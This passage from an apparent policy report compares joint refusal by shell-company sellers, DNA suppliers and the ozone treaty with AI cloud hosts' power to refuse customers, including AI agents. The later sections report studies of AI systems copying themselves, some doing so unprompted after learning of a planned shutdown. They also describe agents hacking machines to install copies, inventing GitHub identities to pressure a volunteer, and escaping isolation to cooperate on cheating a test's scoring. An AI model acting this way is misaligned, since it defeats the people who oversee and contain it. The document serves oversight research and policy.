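In the first shell company experiment, stricter laws were associated with better behaviour, but they accounted for only 17% of the variation between countries. The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021 with about 5,400 emails. Offers of anonymous companies rose from 8.7% of emails to 10%, even though many countries had tightened their rules on company ownership in the meantime. Requests for certified documents fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, while refusals increased from 10.5% to 14.5%.

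The second pool contained different firms, so the small rise in offers proves little. That difference less easily explains the lack of any improvement. One popular reform was a public register on which companies declare their real owners, but the British register, which at one point listed a Mr Jesus Christ, resident in Heaven, did not check the declarations.

*Banking bad?* (Findley, Nielson and Sharman, 2024) reports a related experiment, which asked every internationally connected bank in the world for accounts on behalf of shell companies with different levels of risk. Like the firms that sell shell companies, the banks paid little attention to the differences in risk. Yet when a card network complained about a particular spammer's account and threatened a fine, banks closed the account within weeks. A general duty to notice suspicious customers gives a bank much less reason to act than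 a complaint like that does.

### The DNA supplier test

Companies that make DNA to order serve thousands of ordinary laboratories, but someone could also use them to make a dangerous virus. Many of the larger companies belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members promise to check what customers order and who they are.

In October 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested these checks with the FBI's approval. The team ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed more than 50 million people, from 38 suppliers. Thirty-six of them shipped the fragments, including 12 of the 13 consortium members tested, the team's leader told the US Senate (Esvelt, 2024, *Safety, Security, and Independent Oversight of Research in the Life Sciences*). Only one supplier noticed a hazard and asked for proof of approval, according to Genetic Literacy Project's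 *The Spanish Flu killed 50 million people* (2024).

No supplier broke the law, because American law did not regulate DNA synthesis. Esvelt testified that the consortium did not want to sell harmful DNA to unauthorised people and had asked Congress for regulation. In Esvelt's view, the difficulty was that nobody told suppliers which researchers and projects were legitimate. Others disputed the team's methods. But later unpublished tests involving industry and governments also found the checks inadequate, according to IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a policy guide from an American think tank.

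IFP attributes the weak checks partly to cost, since suppliers pay for checks that benefit everyone else. A human review costs about $14 per customer, while an AI-assisted review costs $1.18 and is about as accurate. Cheaper checks should help, much as making effort free did in the weakest-link experiment. But cost is a poor excuse for a company that hosts AI, because a customer renting sixteen chips pays about $1,000 a day.

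### What screening rules require

As of June 2026, neither the United States, Britain nor the European Union had a rule in effect requiring every DNA supplier to screen its orders.

American policy works through research funding. Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* describes executive orders by Presidents Biden and Trump that told federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. Under the Biden version, suppliers vouched for their own compliance. The advocacy group ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) called for outside audits and surprise tests instead. Suppliers with no federally funded customers could ignore the condition, and in February 2026 AEI's *Competitive Compliance* still described screening as voluntary. A bipartisan bill, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would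 make it compulsory.

The EU included screening in its proposed Biotech Act, and the British government has named mandatory screening as a priority. In a 2026 open letter, scientists and technology executives, including OpenAI's Sam Altman, asked American legislators to mandate screening. They also asked for screening of orders for DNA-making equipment, according to GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping*.

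The American funding condition has had some effect abroad. IFP spoke to a German supplier that bought a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American grants. Large customers could put similar pressure on AI hosts if they cared who else a host served.

### What a persistent customer can expect

If a share $q$ of firms will make an offer, a customer who approaches $n$ of them at random gets at least one offer with probability $1-(1-q)^n$, which is one minus the probability of unanimous refusal given earlier. The table applies this formula to the shell company experiments.

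| Firms and customer | Approaches that led to an anonymous offer | Chance of an offer after 10 approaches | Approaches needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms, around 2011 | 8.7% | 60% | 33 |
| All firms, 2020–21 | 10.0% | 65% | 29 |
| Rich countries | 12.8% | 75% | 22 |
| Developing countries | 8.3% | 58% | 35 |
| Tax havens | 4.0% | 33% | 74 |
| International firms, terrorism version | 5.4% | 43% | 54 |

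An email takes a minute to send, so even 74 approaches are not a major obstacle. The DNA test doesn't need a table like this because about 95% of suppliers shipped at the first request. If the 323 known AI clouds refused as reliably as firms in tax havens, there would be about a one in 500,000 chance that all of them would refuse.

These figures may overstate how many firms would have broken the rules, because some that offered by email to set up a company might have asked for documents before finishing the paperwork. But a real criminal would not choose firms at random. Spammers discussed banks on their forums, and a customer with similar advice would go straight to the laxest firms.

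Refusals also clustered by country, which the averages don't show. In eight places, every attempt failed, which suggests that licensing and audits can make all of a country's firms refuse.

Hosting differs from both industries because it continues after the sale. A firm that sells a shell company may never hear from the customer again, and a supplier cannot recall DNA it has shipped. A host that accepts the wrong customer can still end the service the next day, if it finds out. The rates are therefore better evidence of how often an unwanted workload could start than of how long it would run.

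### Does one careless supplier undo the rest?

IFP rejects the weakest-link view of DNA screening. It argues that screening by about 80% of suppliers would greatly reduce the danger, because a malicious customer who orders from a supplier that screens risks a police investigation. It compares screening to LoJack, a hidden radio transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Car theft fell sharply in cities where fewer than 2% of cars had one, because thieves could not tell which cars to avoid.

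A customer's chance of obtaining a dangerous order depends heavily on whether failed attempts are investigated. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and catch 90% of dangerous orders, which is close to IFP's goal. A single order then has a 28% chance of success. A customer who faces no consequences for failed orders and tries ten suppliers has a 96% chance of succeeding at least once. If every failed order led to an arrest, the chance would stay at 28% regardless of how many suppliers the customer planned to try. If half of failed orders led to an arrest, the chance would be 44%.

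This answers the objection well when police take failed attempts seriously and customers can't tell which suppliers screen. In IFP's own model, screening by only a few suppliers achieves almost nothing, and the benefits grow quickly once more than 50% to 60% take part. About 70% of the roughly 200 suppliers of gene-length DNA are in the United States, China and the EU. Mandates there would reach the lower end of IFP's target only if nearly every supplier obeyed, and the shell company experiments give reason not to assume that.

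AI hosts meet these conditions less well. A would-be poisoner who orders a virus gives police a reason to investigate, but someone who asks to rent sixteen chips has usually done nothing illegal and can try another host if refused. American hosts also take a legal risk if they volunteer a customer's records to the government. The 96% figure is the better guide until failed attempts have consequences.

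### A similar test for cloud providers

SemiAnalysis's tests of AI clouds measured how well providers keep each customer's data from other customers, not whether they would refuse a customer. If someone has run an equivalent of *Global Shell Games* on cloud companies, the results are not widely known.

Such a test would be fairly easy to design. Researchers could ask each of the 323 known providers to rent them two eight-chip servers for a month. Some requests would come from an ordinary software firm. Others would come from a month-old shell company that won't say what it plans to run and offers to pay extra. The researchers would record whether each provider asked who the customer was and what the servers were for, and whether it offered a contract. They would withdraw before signing, because signing in a false name could be a crime.

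With 323 providers, the researchers could estimate an acceptance rate of 10% to within about three percentage points. The effect of warning signs would be harder to measure. If half the providers received the version with warning signs and half received the version without them, a drop in acceptance from 10% to 5% could still be due to chance. Sending both versions to every provider, some months apart, would probably detect a drop of that size.

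A harder test would measure what hosts notice after a customer starts running a program. EBRC's *End-to-End Stress Testing (E2EST) of DNA Synthesis Screening*, a project planned for 2024 and 2025, aimed to vary the customers and the DNA they ordered, and to consult suppliers and police on the design. For a cloud version, a provider's management could agree to the test without telling the staff who do the checks. The researchers would then run a harmless program that uses chips and network connections in the same way as a system the host has promised to refuse, and measure how long the staff take to notice. The staff may never notice if the host has promised not to look at its customers' data, whereas a DNA supplier can read every order it receives.

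## The worldwide ban on ozone-depleting gases

Every member state of the United Nations has joined the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to phase out gases that damage the ozone layer. This layer, high in the atmosphere, absorbs ultraviolet sunlight that causes skin cancer. The best-known of these gases are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners and insulating foam.

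The ban is the most successful of the joint refusals described so far. If two hundred governments had decided independently, some would probably not have joined, but the treaty's design made each government's best choice depend on what the others chose.

### How the treaty works

Twenty-four countries negotiated the treaty, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995, and the rest of the world had until 2010. Many manufacturers switched to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which also damage ozone, so the treaty phases those out too. *A renewed rise in global HCFC-141b emissions between 2017–2021* reports that rich countries finished in 2020 and developing countries have until 2030.

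The treaty limits both a country's production and its consumption of each gas, and it defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. If it limited only production, a country could have closed its CFC factories and imported the same gas from a country outside the treaty.

Developing countries started with easier limits but had to reach the same end point. Since an amendment in 1990, rich countries have paid developing countries' compliance costs through a Multilateral Fund. They had contributed $2.27 billion by July 2007, according to economist Scott Barrett's *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008).

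The treaty also bans members from trading with non-members in the gases and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The negotiators had meant to extend the ban to products made *with* the gases, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs. Experts decided this was not feasible, and members never adopted it.

### Why joining became the better choice

Without the trade ban, protecting the ozone layer is a prisoners' dilemma. All countries are better off if they all cut their emissions, but each does better still if it leaves the cutting to others. Barrett argues in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that trade sanctions turn the decision to join into a *coordination game*, in which each country wants to do what most others are doing.

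Some invented numbers show how. Suppose there are 101 identical countries, and each earns one unit a year from trading these products with each of the others. Joining costs a country 20 units, after subtracting what it gains from its own cuts. Members can trade only with members, and non-members only with non-members. If $k$ other countries have joined, joining is the better choice when

$$k - 20 > 100 - k, \quad \text{or} \quad k > 60$$

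A country does better outside the treaty if fewer than 60 others have joined, and better inside if more than 60 have. Each country that joins shrinks the market left to those outside. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* describes a tipping point of this kind in the market for refrigerants. Paying each new member 10 units would lower the threshold from 60 to 55. Without the trade ban, joining would cost 20 units no matter how many others had joined.

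Threats to restrict trade are often not credible, because the restrictions also hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett thinks this threat was credible because CFC production would have moved to non-members if members had kept trading with them, so members had their own reason to restrict trade. The payments made the threat fairer to poor countries, which would otherwise have had to choose between sanctions and an expensive change of technology.

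Members never had to impose the trade ban. When Russia looked likely to break its commitments, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Barrett reports that this worked.

Nobody imposed the sanctions, so it is hard to know how many countries joined because of them. Barrett lists other advantages: ozone loss harms every country, replacing the gases was fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were in the best position to sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that the benefits were large enough to justify some influential countries acting alone. The trade ban therefore probably mattered most for reluctant countries that joined later.

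A coordination game can also end in the bad outcome, as the weakest-link experiments showed. Barrett and Dannenberg (2022) conclude in *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* that if countries decide separately whether to tie trade to a public good, the best they can hope for is coordination, which is unreliable. The Montreal Protocol put the trade ban in the treaty itself, so members did not have to decide separately.

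### The CFC-11 violation

Manufacturers used the gas CFC-11 mainly to make foam. Governments had reported almost no production since 2006, but old foam in buildings and refrigerators still releases it. As that stock shrank, the amount in the air should have fallen faster each year.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018), in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11*, reported that the decline in the atmospheric concentration of CFC-11 had slowed from about 0.85% a year between 2002 and 2012 to 0.4% a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017.

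Scientists can calculate emissions from such measurements because they know roughly how long the gas lasts:

$$E = \frac{B}{\tau} + \frac{dB}{dt}$$

Here $E$ is yearly emissions, $B$ is the amount in the air, and $\tau$ is the gas's average lifetime, which Montzka and colleagues take to be 57.5 years. In 2016 the air held roughly 5.4 million tonnes, and about 94,000 tonnes of it broke down that year. But the total shrank by only about 22,000 tonnes, so the world must have emitted around 72,000. The researchers' fuller model gives an average of 67,000 tonnes a year for 2014 to 2016, which is 13,000 ± 5,000 tonnes more than in the previous decade.

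Changes in high-altitude winds could account for up to half of the apparent rise. Demolition of old buildings was another innocent explanation, but it should have released the gas first in rich countries, and American emissions had fallen. The most likely explanation was unreported new production.

The first clue to the source of the extra CFC-11 came from the Mauna Loa Observatory in Hawaii, where scientists collected air samples every week. In autumn, some samples contained high levels of two other industrial gases that eastern Asia emits in large amounts. From 2013, these samples also contained extra CFC-11, and wind records linked them to eastern Asia.

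In *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations*, Rigby, Park and colleagues (2019) then combined frequent measurements from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan with weather models to trace where each plume of polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, according to Dialogue Earth's *How we traced mystery emissions of CFCs back to eastern China*. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase.

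The measurements could not show which industry was responsible. But the University of Bristol's *Scientists discover the source of new CFC emissions* notes that the New York Times and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had already reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11. China's environment ministry disputed the 2019 findings, according to HVAC&R News' *Has China halted illegal production of CFC-11?*, but it agreed to build a monitoring network and raise penalties.

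Emissions then fell quickly. The figures in the table come from *Factsheet for two papers* (2021) by NOAA, the American agency that runs one of the two global sampling networks.

| Period | World emissions (tonnes a year) | Eastern China (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56,000 ± 10,000 | 7,200 ± 1,500 |
| Years of high emissions, from 2014 | 70,000 ± 10,000 | 15,000 ± 4,000 |
| 2019 | 52,000 ± 10,000 | 5,000 ± 1,000 |

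*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) attributes the drop to stricter enforcement in China and elsewhere, because emissions fell before the pandemic. Eastern China accounted for about 60% of the fall. Nobody has identified where the rest of the emissions came from, because too few monitoring stations are close enough to other industrial regions.

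Chinese inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production in late 2018 and 2019, far less than the air measurements implied. Without those measurements, the problem would have looked minor.

Emissions of carbon tetrachloride, a banned solvent, are another anomaly. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* estimates that the region still emitted about 7,600 tonnes a year. But factories may legally use the chemical as a raw material, so these emissions do not prove a violation.

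The episode also shows a limit of Barrett's theory, which treats each country as a single decision-maker. Barrett argues that a treaty able to deter countries from staying out can also deter them from cheating, because a country gains no more by cheating than by never joining. But the reports from China pointed to private foam makers, and a threat to China's trade affects them only if the Chinese government can find them. A state that joined a ban on an AI system would have the same difficulty finding its own hosts, as China had with bitcoin miners.

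### Why the damage was small, and whether AI is similar

As the OECD points out, a tonne of CFC-11 does the same damage wherever someone releases it, so the harm depends on total emissions. Emissions should have been falling, so the excess from 2014 to 2018 was larger than the measured rise. Montzka and colleagues estimate the excess at 17,000 to 37,000 tonnes a year, or 5% to 11% of the late-1980s peak. They expect the illegal production to add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere, even though much of the gas is still trapped in foam.

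Some harms from AI, such as mass fraud, grow with the number of copies running, much as ozone damage grows with total emissions, but others need only a single copy. Even where the total matters, a program is easier to replace than a gas. Making another tonne of CFC-11 takes raw materials and a factory, and when China closed illegal plants, it stopped their production. When a host shuts down one copy of an AI system, the customer still has the file and can run it on another machine within hours.

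The supply of AI chips is more like the supply of CFCs. Chips come from large factories, and installed chips will keep running after production stops, much as old foam keeps releasing CFC-11. But a government can switch off or confiscate installed chips, while collecting the gas from millions of walls and refrigerators would be very hard.

A bigger difference is that outsiders can measure CFC emissions. CFC-11 spreads around the world and stays in the air for decades, so researchers in Hawaii, South Korea and Japan could detect Chinese emissions without China's permission. A running AI system leaves no such trace, and no comparable method yet exists for measuring AI use from outside.

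Satellites can nonetheless photograph a large data centre's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and a site that draws a hundred megawatts is hard to disguise as a warehouse. At 20 kilowatts per copy, such a site could run about 5,000 copies of a trillion-weight model, so outside observers could probably tell if a country was building capacity for a very large workload. But they could not tell what the chips were running, whereas extra CFC-11 in the air is itself evidence of a violation.

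Air sampling also misses small amounts. The estimated rise of 13,000 tonnes a year was uncertain by 5,000 tonnes, so a leak of 5,000 tonnes a year might have gone unnoticed. This hardly matters for the ozone layer, because a leak too small to measure does little harm. But one copy of an AI system is enough for some purposes, and the two servers it runs on would not show up in satellite images.

Governments also had time to respond, because chlorine builds up slowly. Emissions began to rise in 2013, scientists reported the rise in 2018, and emissions were back to their earlier level in 2019. Those six years of violations did limited damage. A fraud operation or an AI system that spreads by itself could do most of its harm in much less time.

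Finally, buyers of CFC-11 had substitutes. These buyers wanted insulation or refrigeration and gained nothing from damaging the ozone layer. Some foam makers apparently still went back to the banned gas, but substitutes let most companies obey the treaty and stay in business.

Many AI customers are in a similar position. If hosts refuse an unsafe model, a company that wants a cheap assistant for its accounts can switch to a different one, provided it works about as well. But a fraudster who wants a model that will deceive people is paying for the harmful behaviour itself, so a safer model is no substitute.

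## When the customer is an AI agent

In the cases so far, people looked for hosts, but an AI agent could look for one itself. It could write to all 323 known AI clouds within minutes and reapply under a new name to any that refused. But it has no passport or employer and can't appear in court, so a host that checks its customers has obvious grounds to turn it away.

An agent consists of a program and a model, which may run in different places. The program holds the agent's instructions and memory and fits on a very cheap server. The model chooses the agent's actions and usually needs AI chips. If the program uses Claude or GPT over the internet, the model's developer can stop the agent by closing an account, no matter who hosts the program. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested published models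 because a copy that relies on OpenAI's servers stops when OpenAI shuts them down. An agent built on published weights can copy its model wherever it moves, and then only the owners of suitable chips can refuse to host it.

### Could the world shut such agents out?

In *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024), METR, an American non-profit that tests AI systems, found no decisive barrier to large numbers of AI agents running without supervision. It also thought it would be impractical for authorities to shut down agents hidden in many separate clusters of chips.

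Sceptics answer that it is easier to stop agents from paying for computing than to stop online crime. An agent with stolen money still has to rent or buy machines while companies and police are looking for it. More agents can do more work, but they also leave more traces. To remain a serious threat, the agents would also have to improve as fast as the leading developers' models, with far fewer chips.

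People closer to METR's view reply that nobody tracks most of the chips already sold, and that an agent could pay humans to obtain some. One person making this argument had just rented three eight-chip H100 servers, enough to run a trillion-weight model, without an identity check. But people with this view concede that the world could probably keep such agents away from most of the chip supply. They claim only that agents of roughly human ability, like hacker networks, would be hard to eliminate completely.

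The two sides are fairly close on how large such a population could grow, but they differ more on whether a small one matters. It might matter if governments wanted to pause AI development, because agents that nobody controls could carry on with it. One participant guessed that this would make a serious pause 20% less likely to work. Sceptics think governments able to agree on a pause could also agree to cut off the agents. That seems too optimistic to me, because cutting off the agents needs the cooperation of hundreds of hosts, whereas a pause needs that of a few large developers with known addresses.

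Developers now treat replication as less urgent. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has removed it from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and that OpenAI no longer holds up releases over it. A more recent METR report (2026), discussed in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, covers "rogue deployments" inside AI companies. An agent that secretly runs on its developer's own chips doesn't need an outside host, so only the developer can refuse it.

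An agent that leaves its developer's servers can get a machine in three ways: from a host that agrees to serve it, from a host that doesn't know what it is serving, or by breaking into someone else's machine.

### A host that agrees

At least two companies advertise servers to AI agents. Conway Research's *Automaton* describes the company's cloud as "infrastructure where the customer is AI". Each agent creates a cryptocurrency wallet, pays for its own computing, and stops when the money runs out. It can also pay for a new server and start a "child" agent there. No human has to set up an account, although a human creator writes the first instructions and keeps the right to audit the agent. The other company, EQVPS, rents out virtual servers and promises that an agent can register, pay and start one with "no human, no card, no KYC".

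Both descriptions are sales material. In February 2026 Conway's founder, Sigil Wen, said that thousands of agents were already running, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0*, but his statement is the only evidence for this. Nobody appears to have independently counted either company's customers.

These companies will host an agent's program but are much less willing to host a powerful model. Conway offers its agents Claude, GPT and Gemini, whose developers could cut off Conway or individual agents. It also offers Kimi K2.5, whose developer has no such control because the weights are published. EQVPS advertises ordinary virtual servers, which are too small for a large model. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that wallets let an agent pay without human approval, but whoever operates the agent's servers can still switch it off.

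*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes what an agent would need to keep running without a sponsor. Its expected income must at least cover its costs, and it must be able to move between hosts, because an agent with plenty of money still stops if its only host shuts it down. The paper cites a developer whose agent earned about $200 in a week from blog posts. Air and colleagues put the rent of a single A100 chip, which can run a small but capable model, at $1 to $2 an hour, or $168 to $336 a week. The blogging agent's income would therefore just cover a small model at the lowest price. Running one copy of a trillion-weight model costs about $7,100 a week.

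In April 2026 Qu and colleagues wrote that no fully self-sovereign agent existed yet. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) had likewise found no true "free agents" in January. One reason Qu and colleagues gave was that agents could not yet reliably earn enough to support themselves. On the Remote Labor Index, a test using real freelance projects, the best agent in 2025 completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. Qu and colleagues expected this obstacle to shrink, because running costs are falling and an agent needs to be profitable in only one narrow kind of work.

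Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai tested what AI agents can do once they have a machine. They told 32 AI systems to make a running copy of themselves and gave each system ten attempts. Eleven succeeded at least once. The success rate rose with model size, from 10% for a model with 14 billion weights to 70% for one with 123 billion. In a separate scenario, some systems learned during another task that humans intended to shut them down, and copied themselves without being told to.

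The researchers supplied the target machine and allowed the systems to use it, so in effect they played the willing host. The trials suggest that little technical difficulty remains once a host has agreed, but they don't show that an agent could find or pay for one. Qu and colleagues conclude that central control "affects prevalence, not existence", which restates the weakest-link objection.

### A host that does not know

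*RepliBench*, a 2025 paper from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested several of the skills an agent would need to deceive a host. Models did well with cryptocurrency payments and simulated versions of cloud companies' websites, but every model failed a simple identity check. AISI expected better image generators to change that soon, so the result is now weak evidence that identity checks keep agents out. *RepliBench* tested the skills separately, so a model that passes each test may still fail to combine them.

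In July 2026 AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times, and in ten runs agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and used them to press a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused. Other agents later found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

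AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, and it can't yet say how much the agents believed the situation was real. None of the behaviour it describes involved agents renting servers to run copies of themselves. But an agent that can keep up several false identities on GitHub could probably do the same with a cloud company that asks for little more than an email address.

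An agent can easily apply to many providers. In the 2020–21 shell company experiment, a customer needed 29 approaches for a 95% chance of being offered an anonymous company, and an agent could make them all at once. A burst of similar applications is conspicuous, but only to someone who can see all of them. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns of automated server rental. One host may see only one application, so this monitoring would work best at a hyperscaler, a payment company or a reseller that supplies many small hosts.

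An agent could also find a human to open the account. Even a strict, honestly run identity check would then let the agent rent a machine, but the check would still be useful because it would record the name of a real person whom police could question.

Once an American host learns that a customer is an AI agent, it can usually end the service without having to prove a crime, though it might not choose to. Hosts respond quickly to unpaid bills and reports of hacking, but they have little reason to investigate an agent that pays on time and draws no complaints, so they may never discover that they have a customer to refuse.

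### A machine taken without consent

A provider's refusal doesn't stop an agent that breaks into a machine. In May 2026 Air and colleagues, at the American group Palisade Research, reported the first demonstration of a model breaking into a machine and installing a working copy of itself there. The researchers told the agents to do this and named the target. Claude and GPT can't copy their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen, whose weights are published.

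The paper's success rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. For the first target, the table gives the rates with and without those runs.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Share of all runs | Share without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 72% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 15% | 33% |
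| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 7% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 27% | 33% |

The lower percentages are a poor guide to what a criminal could achieve, because anyone with a copy of a published model can train it to stop refusing.

In another test, the researchers started one agent on a machine in Canada. Within 2 hours and 41 minutes, and without further human help, it had produced a chain of three copies, in the United States, Finland and India. Each copy made the next one. The researchers then ended the test.

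Air and colleagues had rented all four machines themselves and given each target a deliberate weakness and no real defences. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". The agents also didn't have to find exposed servers with enough AI chips on the internet, which the researchers think is probably the main obstacle to agents spreading this way outside the laboratory.

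Palisade also published a simulation in which copies spread at the measured rates and never run out of targets. It produced 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. The number of copies therefore doubled about every 53 minutes. At two H100s per copy, another eight hours at that rate would fill all the AI chips that Epoch AI thinks were in operation at the end of 2025. Palisade calls the simulation an upper limit, and real growth would slow much earlier, as the agents ran out of vulnerable machines.

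In the earlier formula for the average number of running copies, $K$ would now be the number of vulnerable machines, and $U$ the time until an owner notices the intruder. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect a break-in, while making a copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, so an agent could copy itself many times before it is noticed. But unlike a willing host, which can take the agent back the next day, the owner wants the intruder gone and will usually repair the weakness, so each discovery tends to reduce $K$. The weak security that SemiAnalysis found at some neoclouds makes the initial $K$ larger.

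The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 involved far more agents. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a hacking test that mistakenly included some impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were mostly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat.

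These agents were already running on computers OpenAI had provided, and were not attacking Hugging Face to find a new host. The activity wound down after many of their runs ended on July 12, though METR doesn't know why so many ended together. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, notes that agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The investigation did not cover that intrusion, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or the full extent of the damage.

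The finding most relevant to hosting is that the agents cooperated well. Some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gather information for the others, and METR found that the group reached milestones no agent could have reached alone. Crawley and Tanaka had assumed this kind of effect when they calculated a critical population size. The attack makes their assumption more plausible, which strengthens the case for limiting how many copies can run together, but it doesn't provide the numbers for their model.

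### Who is answerable when no person stands behind the account

Courts don't treat an AI system as something that can be liable, so they look to the people who developed, deployed or operated it. Qu and colleagues cite a federal judge in Florida who in 2025 let a product liability case proceed against the developers of a chatbot after a teenager's suicide. If an agent rents its own server, then, someone is still responsible in principle, and the first candidate is whoever launched the agent.

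In most cases, there will be a person behind the agent who wants something. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents than about agents acting on their own. But the person may be anonymous or dead, or may have lost control of the agent years earlier. After several generations of copies that change their own code, it could also be hard to show that the original developer caused a particular harm.

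The host is then the easiest party to find. American law gives hosts fewer duties than European law does, so an American victim may have nobody to sue successfully. An agent might also rent through a company. Some legal scholars argue that a person could set up an American limited liability company, hand its management to software and then leave it with no human members. A court could fine such a company but could not imprison anyone.

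Qu and colleagues discuss going further by giving agents a limited legal personality, so that they could be sued and fined directly and required to carry insurance. They warn that people could use such agents to escape blame for harm they had arranged. They prefer letting courts seize an agent's money while still holding liable anyone who substantially helped the agent or profited from it. That could include a host that advertises that it doesn't check identities.

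Seizing the money is more practical than it sounds. EQVPS accepts USDC and USDT, which are stablecoins (cryptocurrencies tied to the dollar). Only two companies issue them, and each can freeze its coins held at a particular address, so these companies are gatekeepers too. Nobody can freeze bitcoin this way, so an agent that held it would keep its savings, but would still need a host that accepts bitcoin.

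## Proposals to make providers and states refuse together

American hosts have no general duty to find out who rents their chips. Most proposals for joint refusal begin with such a duty, because a host that doesn't know its customers can't tell which ones to refuse. More ambitious proposals would let a government order a shutdown, use the chip supply to pressure foreign hosts, or bind states by treaty.

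### Customer checks

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require cloud companies to check their largest customers, much as banks check theirs. The requirement would apply once a customer had bought a set number of computing operations, initially about as many as were used to train GPT-4, at an estimated cost of $50 million. Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, so they could work out the total from their invoices without looking at customers' data.

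A customer near the threshold would have to prove its identity, name its directors and anyone who owns a quarter of it or otherwise controls it, and describe what the computing is for. The host would track the customer's total computing use, perhaps with warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would cut off a customer that reached the threshold without having been checked. It would also report "high-risk" customers to the government, such as those whose funding has no clear source. The government could then order the host to pause or end the service.

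A host that disobeyed would face penalties. Egan and Heim argue that these must be large enough to notice, and they cite the history of banking as evidence. From the early 1970s, American banks had to report large cash transactions, but regulators didn't enforce the rule and few banks complied. After regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000 in 1985, other banks reported far more transactions, and customers became more evasive.

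*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles for hosts. *Securers* protect models from theft. *Record keepers* log how much computing each customer uses. *Verifiers* check customers' claims, such as that they hold a required licence. *Enforcers* cut off customers who break the rules, or disable an AI system that spreads like a computer worm. Airlines already do similar work for governments when they check passengers' identities and deny some of them boarding.

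Hosts already do much of the first two jobs for their own reasons. Verification is harder. Heim and colleagues think a host can probably tell from billing and basic technical data whether a customer is training a model or running one. But it can't tell what data went into the model, or whether the customer ran a particular safety test, unless the customer gives the host access to its code and data.

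Microsoft has supported customer checks since 2023. It also wanted the government to license the data centres that train and run the most capable models, according to Fortune's *Microsoft president says the U.S. must create an A.I. regulatory agency* (2023). On December 8, 2026, its president, Brad Smith, renewed the call for checks, urging the government to require large American cloud companies to screen customers who develop AI and to report questionable behaviour (The News International, *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers*, 2026). The main aim is to stop Chinese developers from getting around chip controls by renting from American clouds. Smith also presented the checks as a safeguard for models with published weights.

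Congress would have to decide the penalties. Smith also asked Congress to give a federal agency legal authority over AI safety, like the Food and Drug Administration's authority over medicines, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

Licensing would give the government the most power over hosts, because it could close one that served the wrong customers. In the shell company experiment, several countries that regulated the firms had almost perfect records. But licensing would be hard on small hosts, and Microsoft would benefit if its smaller competitors had to meet requirements it can easily afford. Customer checks in finance have become very expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion in 2022 complying with rules against financial crime. Their scheme would avoid most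 of this burden because few customers or providers would reach the threshold.

### Split jobs and small jobs

Customers could evade the same threshold by dividing their rentals into smaller ones. When American banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, some customers split theirs into smaller ones, a practice called *structuring*, which Congress later made a crime. Egan and Heim expect AI customers to try it too. A host may notice one customer posing as several, but it can't see what that customer rents from other hosts.

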